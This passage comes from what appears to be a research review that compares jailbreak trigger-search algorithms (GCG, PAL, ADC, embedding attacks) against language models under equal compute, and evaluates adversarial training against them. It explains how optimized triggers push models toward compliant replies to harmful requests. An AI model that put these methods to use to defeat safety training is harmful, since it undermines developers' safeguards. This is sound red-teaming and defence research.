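Words are the most predictable of these units. In the BPE tokenizers that Zheng and colleagues studied, tokens don't cross the spaces between words, so changing one word doesn't change the tokens of the others. The main exception is a word that gains or loses the space before it, as with "anyhow" in GPT-4o's tokenizer.

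A character edit can change more tokens than a token edit, even though it looks smaller. *Tokenization Matters!* (2024) gives an example in which leaving out the space between "moves" and "table" led a model's tokenizer to split the text wrongly, and the model then answered incorrectly. Character edits therefore have high locality when distance is counted in characters changed, but less when it is counted in tokens changed.

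Character edits have a much smaller neighbourhood than token swaps. A 20-token trigger with about 80 characters, each replaceable by any of 94 other printable characters, has 7,520 possible character replacements, compared with 639,980 token swaps. But changing one word into another may take several edits, and the misspellings along the way may have high losses. A model that takes tokens as input also has no embedding for each character in the text, so it provides no direct gradient for replacing one. HotFlip could rank character changes by gradient because its classifier took characters as input.

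BPE builds its tokens from bytes, of which there are only 256. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte but "é" takes two. Changing one of those two bytes can produce a sequence that isn't valid text, and so can ending a list of token IDs partway through a character. Invalid sequences can't pass through a text interface unchanged.

### What to report about the interface

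A trigger that fails the round trip can still be a valid finding, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer can give it token IDs directly, and an auditor may want to know how the model responds to them. Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolbox accepts either tokens or text for models with local weights, but only text for models behind a remote service. The same trigger may therefore reveal a weakness in an open model but be irrelevant to a chat service running that model.

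A report on a trigger search should state:

- whether the tester sent token IDs, a complete string of text or separate chat messages
- which tokenizer and chat template the model used
- whether the round-trip check covered the whole conversation or only the trigger
- whether the success rate comes from the original IDs or from the text after re-encoding.

The chat template can change the text before the tokenizer receives it. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* constructed six cases in which a template was applied to a conversation again, and the text stayed the same in only two. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same message can produce different tokens on different days. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox therefore saves every token ID the model receives at each step, including those from the template and the system message (the developer's standing instructions).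 With this record and the trigger's text, another tester can check whether the text still produces the same tokens.

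## Encodings compared under equal compute

Many of the comparisons so far changed the encoding together with something else, such as the budget, the starting point or the judge. Earlier research on attacking text classifiers had the same problem. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out that papers proposing a new search algorithm often changed the search space too, so a higher success rate could come from a better algorithm or from a space that permits more changes. They therefore compared algorithms within the same space, and repeated the comparison for several spaces and query budgets. They recommend a greedy search that ranks words by importance when time is short or the input is long, and otherwise beam search or particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best ones found so far.

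A test of encodings needs to hold the search rule constant and vary the encoding. Two large benchmarks from 2026 control only for compute. They give every method the same amount, but each method keeps its own encoding, search rule and settings.

### Counting the cost of a search

Some methods use more compute per step than others, so giving each the same number of steps would be unfair. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports the average compute per step for five methods attacking Llama 3.1 8B.

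| Method | What the search does | FLOPs per step | Relative to GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts, with a language model as the mutation operator | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | Runs GCG with a score based on sampled replies | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4.2 |
| GCG | Tests a batch of token swaps | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| BEAST | Builds a trigger token by token with beam search | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 |
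| PAIR | Has a second model rewrite the prompt | 9.7 × 10¹³ | 0.3 |

Both benchmarks cap FLOPs instead, and take their counting rule from the same earlier paper. *Claudini* gives the rule as

$$\text{forward pass} = 2Nn, \qquad \text{backward pass} = 4Nn$$

where *N* is the number of model parameters outside the embeddings and *n* is the number of input and output tokens. Computing a gradient takes both passes, so it costs as much as three forward passes. A GCG step with 512 candidates costs 515 forward passes. A relaxed search that updates one trigger and then scores its rounded version pays for four. One GCG step therefore costs as much as about 129 relaxed steps.

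The compute needed for the backward pass therefore matters far more to relaxations than to GCG. If a backward pass took only as much compute as a forward pass, the relaxed search would get a third more steps from the same budget, while GCG would gain almost nothing. Ciosek and colleagues measured a surprisingly large speed-up without the backward pass, which suggests that actual running times can differ from the count in either direction.

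Running time is a poor substitute for FLOPs because it also depends on the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their own version of GCG with nanoGCG, running each 45 times with identical settings. The average final losses were almost the same, at 0.60 and 0.63, but a run took about 60 minutes with their code and 149 with nanoGCG. Comparing methods by running time could therefore make faster code look like a better algorithm.

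When a language model writes the candidates, the natural unit of compute is the token. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs of searches for computer programs rather than prompts. They found that producing one program by evolution took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while writing one from scratch took 4,000 to 6,000. The evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, and both grow during the run. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens as independent sampling.

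At equal token cost, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it won by 23–28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of how compute is counted. Their table supports a weaker claim, because the average advantage fell only from 9% at equal numbers of programs to 7% at equal tokens. The largest correction came from excluding incomplete solutions rather than from equalising tokens. One evolved program had seemed five times as good as its rival but had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. After they excluded such programs, evolution's advantage on that task was 2%.

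The accounting problem also applies to prompts. In ToxSearch, the operator with the highest success rate gives the model that writes new prompts ten earlier ones each time, so its inputs are longer than those for synonym replacement. Its lead may be smaller when measured per token instead of per child.

### Fourteen algorithms with plausible targets

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested 14 algorithms on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. For each model they used 15 harmful requests and three random seeds, for a total of 180 tasks. The target was the opening of a compliant reply, and the 20-token trigger started as random tokens. Each run was limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly what one run of GCG uses in its original form.

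On every task, the algorithms were ranked from 1 (lowest loss) to 14 by the lowest loss each had reached, and each algorithm's ranks were averaged across tasks. If all the algorithms were equally good, each would average about 7.5. PAL came first at about 3, followed by MAC at about 3.5, GCG at about 4.5 and RAL at about 5. The two relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, and two beam searches, BEAST and AdvDecoding, ranked below most of the others. HotFlip, which never checks the true loss of its swaps, came last by a large margin.

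To decide which gaps could be chance, Ben-Tov and Sharif used the Nemenyi test. It treats two mean ranks as different if they are further apart than the critical difference:

$$CD = q \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here *k* is the number of algorithms, *N* is now the number of tasks, and *q* is a constant, about 3.35 for 14 algorithms at the 5% level. With 180 tasks, the critical difference is 1.48. PAL's lead over GCG just exceeds it, but MAC's doesn't.

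The test assumes that the tasks are independent, but the three runs on each request and model differ only in their seed. If they counted as one task, *N* would be 60 and the critical difference about 2.6, which is larger than PAL's lead over GCG. The effective number of tasks is probably between 60 and 180. HotFlip's last place is better supported than the ranking of the top methods.

Mean ranks also depend on which algorithms are compared. Ben-Tov and Sharif later combined PAL's settings with MAC's momentum, which averages gradients over several steps, and added the result to the comparison as a fifteenth algorithm. It had the best mean rank, 3.26, but was statistically tied with PAL and MAC. PAL's mean rank worsened to 3.49 because the comparison included one more algorithm.

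The ranking otherwise held up well, agreeing with the ranking by attack success (a correlation of 0.90) and with a ranking on a different problem, making a planted passage appear high in a search engine's results (0.94). But it is weak evidence about the effect of encodings. PAL and HotFlip both store a list of token IDs and use gradients, yet they are at opposite ends of the table.

The beam searches may have ranked low because they used less than a tenth of the budget. They add one token at a time and stop when the trigger is complete. They might have done better if Ben-Tov and Sharif had restarted them until the budget ran out, as *Claudini* does with BEAST.

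### PAL and RAL

PAL is a variant of GCG that samples its candidates slightly differently. It was designed to attack closed models using gradients from an open stand-in, but in this test the stand-in was the target model itself. RAL is the same algorithm with random numbers in place of the gradient, so the shortlist at each position is a random set of tokens. RAL is therefore close to the control experiment missing from the studies of GCG's gradient.

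The gap between them was about two ranks, more than the critical difference of 1.48, so the gradient seems to help. But RAL did about as well as GCG, which uses the gradient. A tester might therefore gain as much from better settings as from access to the gradient.

The comparison between PAL and RAL is somewhat confounded because PAL scores 128 candidates per step and RAL only 32. GCG scores 512. If each candidate takes one forward pass, 500 steps of GCG use as much compute as about 2,000 steps of PAL or 8,000 of RAL. At equal compute, RAL therefore chooses from fewer candidates per step but updates its prompt far more often. Running RAL with 128 candidates would show how much of the gap is due to the gradient.

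The number of steps matters even more when the budget is small. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked the algorithms by the best trigger each had found at earlier points in the runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, one thirtieth of the full budget, GCG has taken only about 17 steps. It changes one token per step, so it can't have replaced all 20 of its random starting tokens. The ranking at 10¹⁶ FLOPs correlated at only 0.58 with the final one, compared with 0.91 at 3 × 10¹⁶ and 0.98 at 10¹⁷. PAL was first throughout. The beam searches ranked higher at small budgets than at the end, but still behind PAL, MAC and RAL.

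### Thirty-three methods with random targets

*Claudini* compares 33 published methods on the random-token task, in which a 15-token trigger has to make the model produce ten random tokens. The budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs allows about 286,000 forward passes, or about 550 steps of GCG, for a model with 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens of text. The table shows the mean loss on targets that were not used to develop or tune the methods.

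| Method | Stored form | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token IDs | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | Probabilities | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | Probabilities | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| LLS (genetic algorithm) | Token IDs | 10.76 | 8.66 | 14.76 | 9.97 | 8.43 | 10.51 |
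| GBDA | Logits | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Embedding vectors | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |

LLS is the genetic algorithm of Lapid and colleagues. It stores the same kind of list as GCG, and its average loss is more than twice GCG's.

These losses seem to be averages per target token. The formula in *Claudini* sums the losses of the ten target tokens, but its printed algorithms divide by the length of the target. The values also make more sense as averages. GBDA's loss on Llama-2 is 12.15, which is higher than the 10.37 per token that the model would have if it gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability.

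On this reading, GCG's average loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each target token. GCG, PGD and ADC are tied, but on most models none of them comes close to making the model produce the target. The main exception is ADC on Gemma-2-2B, where a loss of 0.27 corresponds to a typical probability of 76% per token. Even there, the chance of sampling all ten tokens correctly would be about 7%.

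Although the averages tie, ADC beats GCG on three models and does worse on two, and the loss it reaches ranges from 0.27 to 8.62. Some of this range has to do with compute. A forward pass on a 2-billion-parameter model takes about a third as much compute as on a 7-billion-parameter one, so every method gets more steps on the smaller model. But GCG had the same advantage on Gemma-2-2B and only reached a loss of 1.78. A tester comparing the two methods would have concluded that storing probabilities is much better if they had used only Gemma-2-2B, and much worse if they had used only Llama-2.

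Mask-GCG's average loss of 5.62 is clearly worse than GCG's, largely because of one model. Its loss on Gemma-7B is 12.34, but on the other four models it is close to GCG or better.

As in the other benchmark, methods with the same encoding differ widely. The published method with the lowest average loss, 3.23, is a version of GCG that stores token IDs. AutoPrompt, which differs from GCG mainly in choosing a position first, averages 9.24. Faster-GCG averages about 10.8, although Li and colleagues had found that it matched GCG with an eighth of the evaluations per step. The choice of model can't fully explain this discrepancy, because Li and colleagues also tested Faster-GCG on Llama-2-7B, where its loss in this benchmark was 12.38 and GCG's was 4.15. The random targets, the settings or the new implementation could be responsible. The methods that relax the choice of tokens range from 4.44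 for PGD to 17.77 for COLD-Attack, which adds noise to its logits as it follows the gradient.

### Do relaxations trail?

Ben-Tov and Sharif report that relaxations trail most other methods, while in *Claudini* two relaxations, PGD and ADC, tie with GCG. These results don't conflict, because the only relaxations among Ben-Tov and Sharif's 14 algorithms were GBDA and PEZ, which also did badly in *Claudini*. Their finding therefore doesn't extend to every search that stores continuous values.

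Different tokenization rules probably don't explain why GBDA and PEZ did badly. If they ran without GCG's retokenization filter, they had more triggers to choose from and still did worse than GCG.

GBDA may have done poorly because it tests real tokens only at the end, whereas PGD and ADC test them after every step and also limit how far the probabilities can spread. This can't be the whole explanation, because PEZ also did poorly even though it runs the model on real tokens at every step. PEZ's tendency to switch back and forth between tokens did not count against it, because Ben-Tov and Sharif used the best loss it reached at any point.

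The tie between PGD and GCG at equal FLOPs also bears on the disagreement between Geisler and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues. It is consistent with the suspicion that giving both methods the same number of steps had put PGD at a disadvantage. *Claudini*'s library also contains EGD, the method of Biswas and colleagues, but the table of losses does not include it.

The algorithms written by AI agents are further evidence for relaxations. The two best, both by Claude Opus 4.6, build on ADC and have an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best published method after tuning, a version of GCG. The agents combined ADC with LSGM, which was originally an addition to GCG and shrinks the gradients that flow back through the model's normalisation layers. An agent running on another model, Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination independently, although it had access to the same library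 of methods.

Two details count against concluding that storing probabilities is best. On Llama-2-7B, the two leading agent-written methods have losses of 4.17 and 4.49, no better than plain GCG's 4.15. Most of the agent-written methods' gains also occurred within a single encoding. On Qwen, ADC's loss fell from 8.62 to 0.63 after an agent added LSGM and adjusted the settings without changing the stored form. That drop of about 8 exceeds the largest gap on Qwen between any two methods in the table above, which is less than 5.

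The agents' records also contain a rough comparison between encodings. On the Qwen targets used for development, a version of GCG with LSGM and momentum reached 4.15, PGD with LSGM reached 8.66, and ADC with LSGM reached 0.54. GCG stores token IDs, and its result falls between those of the other two, which both store probabilities, so the encoding doesn't predict the order. The agent also put uneven effort into the methods, trying seven adjusted versions of the ADC variant and none of the PGD variant.

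### How tuning changes the result

Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly ran each algorithm with the settings from its original paper, and they list tuning for each model as future work. *Claudini* shows how much tuning could matter. It used an automatic tuning program to try 100 settings for each of 25 methods, always on Qwen-2.5-7B, and then ran the best settings on new targets and on the other models.

| Method | Settings | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
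|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Default | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG | Tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC | Default | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC | Tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |

The tuned versions of GCG and ADC perform equally well on Qwen. On the other four models, GCG's new settings also helped, while ADC's new settings made it worse on all four. GCG and ADC tied at default settings, but GCG has a clear lead with the tuned ones. The default settings may not be neutral either, since each method's designers chose them for particular models and targets.

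ADC may be more sensitive to its settings. One of the fixed settings that Hu and colleagues tried also worked on one model and failed on another. A search over probabilities has to balance the size of its steps against how strongly it pushes the probabilities towards single tokens, and the right balance may differ between models. GCG doesn't need this balance. But the comparison covers only one method of each kind, so the difference may be specific to ADC.

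Tuning can also erase the advantage of a new idea. *Claudini* kept only the direction-first ranking of token swaps from *TAO-Attack* and ran it with the standard loss. At default settings, this version had an average loss of 3.26, against 4.43 for GCG, and a lower loss on all five models. After tuning, GCG reached 3.26 and TAO-Attack 3.46.

### Access, templates and targets

Some methods in these benchmarks used more information than would be available in practice. Ben-Tov and Sharif call RAL the strongest black-box algorithm in their comparison, but it needs the probabilities of the target tokens. LLS had a similar advantage in *Claudini*, which scores LLS's candidates by their exact loss instead of by the similarity of replies, but LLS still did badly.

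To compare only how well each method minimises the loss, *Claudini* removes handwritten prompt templates, special starting triggers, judge models, penalties for unnatural text and extra weight on the first target token. It warns that a method may do poorly because it depends on the missing parts, not because it is weak. COLD-Attack, for example, lost two of the three terms in its objective.

Leaving such parts in would cause a worse problem, because a comparison of complete methods could then attribute their effects to the search. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a handwritten template that an earlier method places around its trigger. With twenty exclamation marks in place of an optimized trigger, the template scored 72% for attack success on new requests, compared with 2% for the exclamation marks alone. Optimizing a trigger for a single request inside the template raised the average by at most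 about six percentage points.

The choice of target may explain another difference between the benchmarks. Gradient-free RAL did about as well as GCG when the targets were compliant openings, but all the gradient-free methods tested on random tokens had average losses above 10. The model could plausibly write a compliant opening, so many swaps may make one slightly more probable, and random proposals will find some of them. Swaps that make ten unrelated tokens more probable should be rarer, which makes the gradient more useful. However, *Claudini* didn't test RAL, so the gap may reflect the particular gradient-free methods it included. It did test GCG++, a white-box method from the same paper as PAL. GCG++ had an average loss of 6.83, worse than GCG, even though PAL beat GCG in the other benchmark.

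### An experiment that changes only the encoding

A cleaner test could start without gradients, since all the encodings can then share one search rule. The program changes the stored candidate at random, decodes it, and keeps the change if the loss is no higher than before. It uses the same starting triggers, targets and FLOP budget throughout, and could compare four versions:

1. Store token IDs, and replace a random token with another random one.
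2. Store a table of logits, add noise to it, and decode to the most probable token at each position.
3. Store embedding vectors, add noise to them, and decode to the nearest tokens.
4. Do the same as in version 3, but with the vectors in the decoder's table shuffled among the tokens. The model keeps its real embeddings.

The noise should be set so that a move changes the same number of tokens on average in every version. Otherwise a difference in step size would look like an effect of the encoding. Many moves will leave the text unchanged, but the program can detect this without running the model, so they use almost no compute. It should accept these moves, because in versions 2 and 3 the stored numbers can drift towards a new token before the text changes.

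If version 3 beats version 4, similar embeddings help a search find better triggers. If the two do equally well, the distances between embeddings don't help the search. Version 2 doesn't represent similarity between tokens, but a token that has just dropped from the top rank is likely to return to it. Comparing version 2 with version 1 would show whether this memory helps.

The experiment needn't be large. With two methods and 180 independent tasks, the critical difference is 0.15, so the test would detect a method that wins about 57% of the time. 180 different targets would be better than 60 targets with three seeds each. Both methods should have the same tuning budget, and the models used for tuning should not appear in the final test.

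This design does not let relaxations follow a gradient, which is their main attraction. A second experiment could compare GCG with a search that updates a table of probabilities by gradient and then samples 512 real triggers from it. Both would score their candidates by true loss and keep the best. The probability search would have to sample triggers that differ from the current one in a single token, as GCG's candidates do. The main remaining difference would be that GCG keeps only its current tokens from one step to the next, while the probability search also keeps the probabilities of all the alternatives.

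The existing method Soft-GCG is close to this second experiment. Cakar and colleagues designed it to solve a continuous version of GCG's problem while keeping its performance as close as possible to GCG's. But Soft-GCG also drops GCG's comparison of candidates by true loss, so a difference between the two could come from the selection rule as easily as from the encoding. The version with predicted gradients that Ciosek and colleagues tested is a better model of a controlled change because it replaces only one component. However, that component is the source of the gradient, and candidates are still stored as lists of token IDs.

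## What embedding attacks say about robustness to text

All the searches compared so far end with tokens. An embedding attack instead optimizes vectors and feeds them to the model along with an ordinary prompt, without ever converting them to text. Testers use these attacks to examine models with public weights, and developers use them to train models to resist text attacks.

### Attacks that never become text

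Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append vectors to a request and lower the token-forcing loss of an affirmative reply. Each step changes all the vectors at once:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(e_t)\big)$$

*α* is the step size, and the sign function replaces every number in the gradient with +1 or −1. The model's weights stay fixed, and the vectors can have any length. An attack on a single request needed nine steps on average to produce an affirmative reply.

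The attack assumes an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware, since a chat service doesn't accept vectors from its users. They could also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, so embedding attacks matter most if they are easier than fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 iterations. A single set of vectors, optimized on some requests and tested on others, matched that rate after 30 iterations and used less memory.

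Schwinn and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the altered model 3.6%. The best embedding attack raised the altered model's score to 30.9%. However, the attack succeeded on a question if any of many replies contained the right answer, while the original model had only one try. Sampling 100 replies per question from the altered model without optimized vectors recovered almost as much, 27.8%.

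Like the probability simplex, the space of free vectors contains every real token, so searching over vectors is a stricter test of robustness than searching over text. If no vectors can produce a behaviour, no tokens in the same positions can either.

A successful embedding attack shows that the model can still produce the target behaviour, but not whether any text will trigger it. Replacing the attack's vectors with the nearest tokens often destroys their effect.

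### How much more control vectors give

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured the difference in control between vectors and tokens. His program changes the vectors at the first *a* positions of a random context, just after the embedding layer. The goal is to make the model produce a sequence of random tokens exactly. If *t*_max is the target length at which half the attacks succeed, then approximately

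$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

where *κ*, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one controlled position can determine. In five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, it ranged from 24 to 128.

On the smallest model, Fort also searched for token replacements. The multiplier was 24.2 for vectors and 0.12 for tokens, so one vector could determine 24 output tokens, while it took about eight input tokens to determine one. This ratio of 200 to 1 probably exaggerates the difference, because the token search went through the positions only once, choosing the best token at each without revisiting earlier choices.

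A counting argument limits how much a better token search could change the ratio. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary, *a* free positions allow *Vᵃ* inputs, and each input produces one output. There are *Vᵗ* possible targets of length *t*, so when *t* is larger than *a*, almost all of them can't be produced by any input. The multiplier for tokens therefore can't exceed about 1, and even with a perfect token search, the multiplier for vectors would still be about 24 times as large on this model.

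Fort explains the difference by the amount of information the attacker controls. He defines the attack resistance as the number of input bits needed to control one output bit:

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a vector and *p* is the number of bits per entry. In the smallest model, a vector has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits and a token has about 15.6, so *χ* is 21.7 for vectors. For tokens, *χ* is 1/*κ*, or 8.3. These two values are much closer to each other than the multipliers are, which Fort takes as support for his explanation.

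The agreement may be partly luck, because a better token search would lower the 8.3 and the model may not use all 16 bits of each entry. Vector size also can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft's Phi-1 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model both use vectors with 2,048 entries, but their multipliers are 43 and 128.

Fort points out that some attackers may be able to change embedding vectors without having the model's weights. Some systems insert encoded documents or images directly among the text embeddings, so whoever controls the document retrieval could control those vectors. Fort also expected adversarial training to change a model's attack resistance, but didn't test this. Later studies of adversarial training mostly measured attack success rather than attack resistance.

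### Training on perturbed embeddings

Searching for token triggers during training is expensive. R2D2, an early method of this kind, runs GCG inside the training loop. According to Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, one R2D2 training example takes 2,570 forward and backward passes. Their own method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, takes 20. It works as follows:

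1. Take a harmful request *x*, a compliant reply *y⁻* and a refusal *y⁺*.
2. Add a small vector to the embedding of each token in the request. Adjust these vectors, together called *δ*, for ten gradient steps to make *y⁻* more probable, while keeping each within a fixed radius.
3. Update the model's weights to make *y⁺* more probable and *y⁻* less probable on the perturbed request.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
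5. Repeat with new requests, computing new perturbations against the updated model.

Without the limits that stop the program from pushing either term too far, the training loss is

$$-\log p(y^+ \mid x+\delta) + \log p(y^- \mid x+\delta) - \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

where *x_u* and *y_u* are an ordinary prompt and its reply.

The radius of the permitted perturbations was between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding. Two embeddings of average length that are at right angles to each other are 1.4 times that length apart, so the permitted region around a token probably contains no other token. Resistance to these perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to swapping even one token.

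*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training against embedding attacks can still help. For a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, it proves that larger embedding perturbations during training lower an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original input. Real language models are far more complex, so tests are needed to show whether the robustness carries over to text.

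### Whether the robustness carries over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with GCG and two methods that write readable prompts, AutoDAN and PAIR. On average, CAT made all the models considerably more robust. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2, but PAIR still often succeeded on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. In a control experiment on Gemma with CAPO, a variant of CAT, fine-tuning without the perturbations did not improve robustness.

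They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks could serve as a proxy for token attacks that needs less compute. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four versions of Gemma. The correlation also doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the request.

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combined the two kinds of training. Half the time, the program rephrases the request persuasively, then perturbs the embeddings of the result. Otherwise it perturbs the embeddings of the original request. The table shows results on 40 requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of six attacks, or the plain request, succeeded. The last two columns show the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered and its score on MT-Bench,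 a test of conversation and instruction following.

| Model | Adversarial training | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | 50.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 53.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 73.3 |
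| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 70.0% | 100% | 99.2% | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 5.0% | 92.5% | 52.4% | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5.0% | 15.0% | 40.4% | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 70.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 12.5% | 82.5% | 42.0% | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% | 70.3 |

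CAT greatly reduced GCG's success on all four models, so training on vectors also helps against token triggers. It helped much less against attacks that rewrite the request. On Llama-3-8B, for example, PAIR still succeeded on 70% of requests. MixAT made the models far more robust to rewriting but didn't consistently help against GCG, and on Llama-3-8B it did worse than CAT.

Adversarial training made the models much less useful. Except for MixAT on Zephyr, the adversarially trained models in the table left about half or more of the harmless requests unanswered. This loss hardly shows in multiple-choice scores. MixAT lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 60.8 to 59.1. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that such tests are often run without the chat template, which is present when the model refuses. They found that Zephyr trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me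 a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?"

Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr cost $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT and $11 with MixAT. MixAT was cheaper than CAT because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding GCG triggers to a tenth of the training examples raised the cost to $80 and lowered the share of requests on which any attack succeeded from 15.0% to 7.5%. Shorter triggers might reduce this cost, since *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on triggers of one length also protects against much longer ones.

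A new attack can completely change how robust a model appears. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that might have come before a given compliant reply. They used these prompts both as an attack and as training data for a new method, DAT, which also perturbs the prompts' embeddings. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on 100 requests.

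| Adversarial training | GCG | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% |

In the MixAT study, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests against Llama-3-8B trained with MixAT and GCG. Here the rate was 77%, almost entirely because of one attack that the earlier test hadn't included. DAT's lead may also depend on which attacks were tested, because DAT trained on prompts written by the method that produced the strongest attack here, and a new attack might expose another gap. Still, the model in the fourth row, trained without embedding perturbations, was much weaker against GCG and against random alterations of the request, which shows that the perturbations contribute something that the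 diffusion prompts don't.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports a less favourable result for training on embeddings. The attacks edited a bad answer until a reward model scored it higher than a good one. Gradient-guided token swaps succeeded in 95.3% of cases without adversarial training, 92.7% after training on perturbed embeddings and 68.3% after training on token swaps. Training on embeddings didn't lower the models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons. This suggests that CAT may make models less useful because it teaches them to refuse, rather than because it perturbs embeddings.

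*SecPO* (2026) is about prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document divert a model from its task. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fixed injected texts reduced the attack success rate to 1.8% on one benchmark. Six versions that trained on optimized vectors had rates between 2.2% and 7.0%. The 1.8% baseline left little room for improvement, but the upper end of this range suggests that some versions made the model less robust.

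### From a failed search to a robust model

If GCG hardly ever succeeds against a trained model, a developer may conclude that the model is robust. This inference requires that

- the search would have found a working trigger if its encoding could express one
- the encoding can express the inputs that real attackers might send
- the objective and the judge capture the behaviour of concern
- the results on the tested requests hold for other requests and repeated attempts.

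The first assumption can fail because of the encoding. For example, GCG never succeeded on an adversarially trained version of Zephyr, but ADC+, which starts by searching over probabilities, found working triggers for it.

The budget can also be too small. In one test by Tamber and colleagues, token swaps eventually pushed an irrelevant passage to the top of the search results in every case, regardless of how the model was trained. But the average number of steps rose from 16 without adversarial training to 24 with four kinds combined. A test that stopped after 20 steps might have made the adversarially trained model look robust.

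Running the same search on the undefended model helps reveal a weak search. GCG succeeded on only 39% of requests against undefended Llama-3-8B, while diffusion-written prompts succeeded on 98%, so GCG was already missing most of the model's weaknesses before CAT. GCG's success rate fell to 4% after CAT, which shows that the training made GCG less effective, but not how many weaknesses remain.

Training could also leave the triggers in place but make the gradient less useful for finding them. To check this, a tester could replace GCG's shortlist with random tokens, as RAL does. If random tokens work better than the shortlist on the trained model but not on the original, training has probably made the gradient misleading.

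CAT's results contradict the second assumption most clearly. GCG adds tokens to a request but leaves the request unchanged, so it can't test whether a different wording would work. A more thorough search for tokens to add wouldn't fix this.

The search objective can also be too narrow. CAT makes particular compliant replies less probable, and the token-forcing loss often rewards openings similar to the ones in those replies. A search may therefore fail only because those openings have become improbable, even though the model would still comply with different wording. A search that scores whole replies would be a better test.

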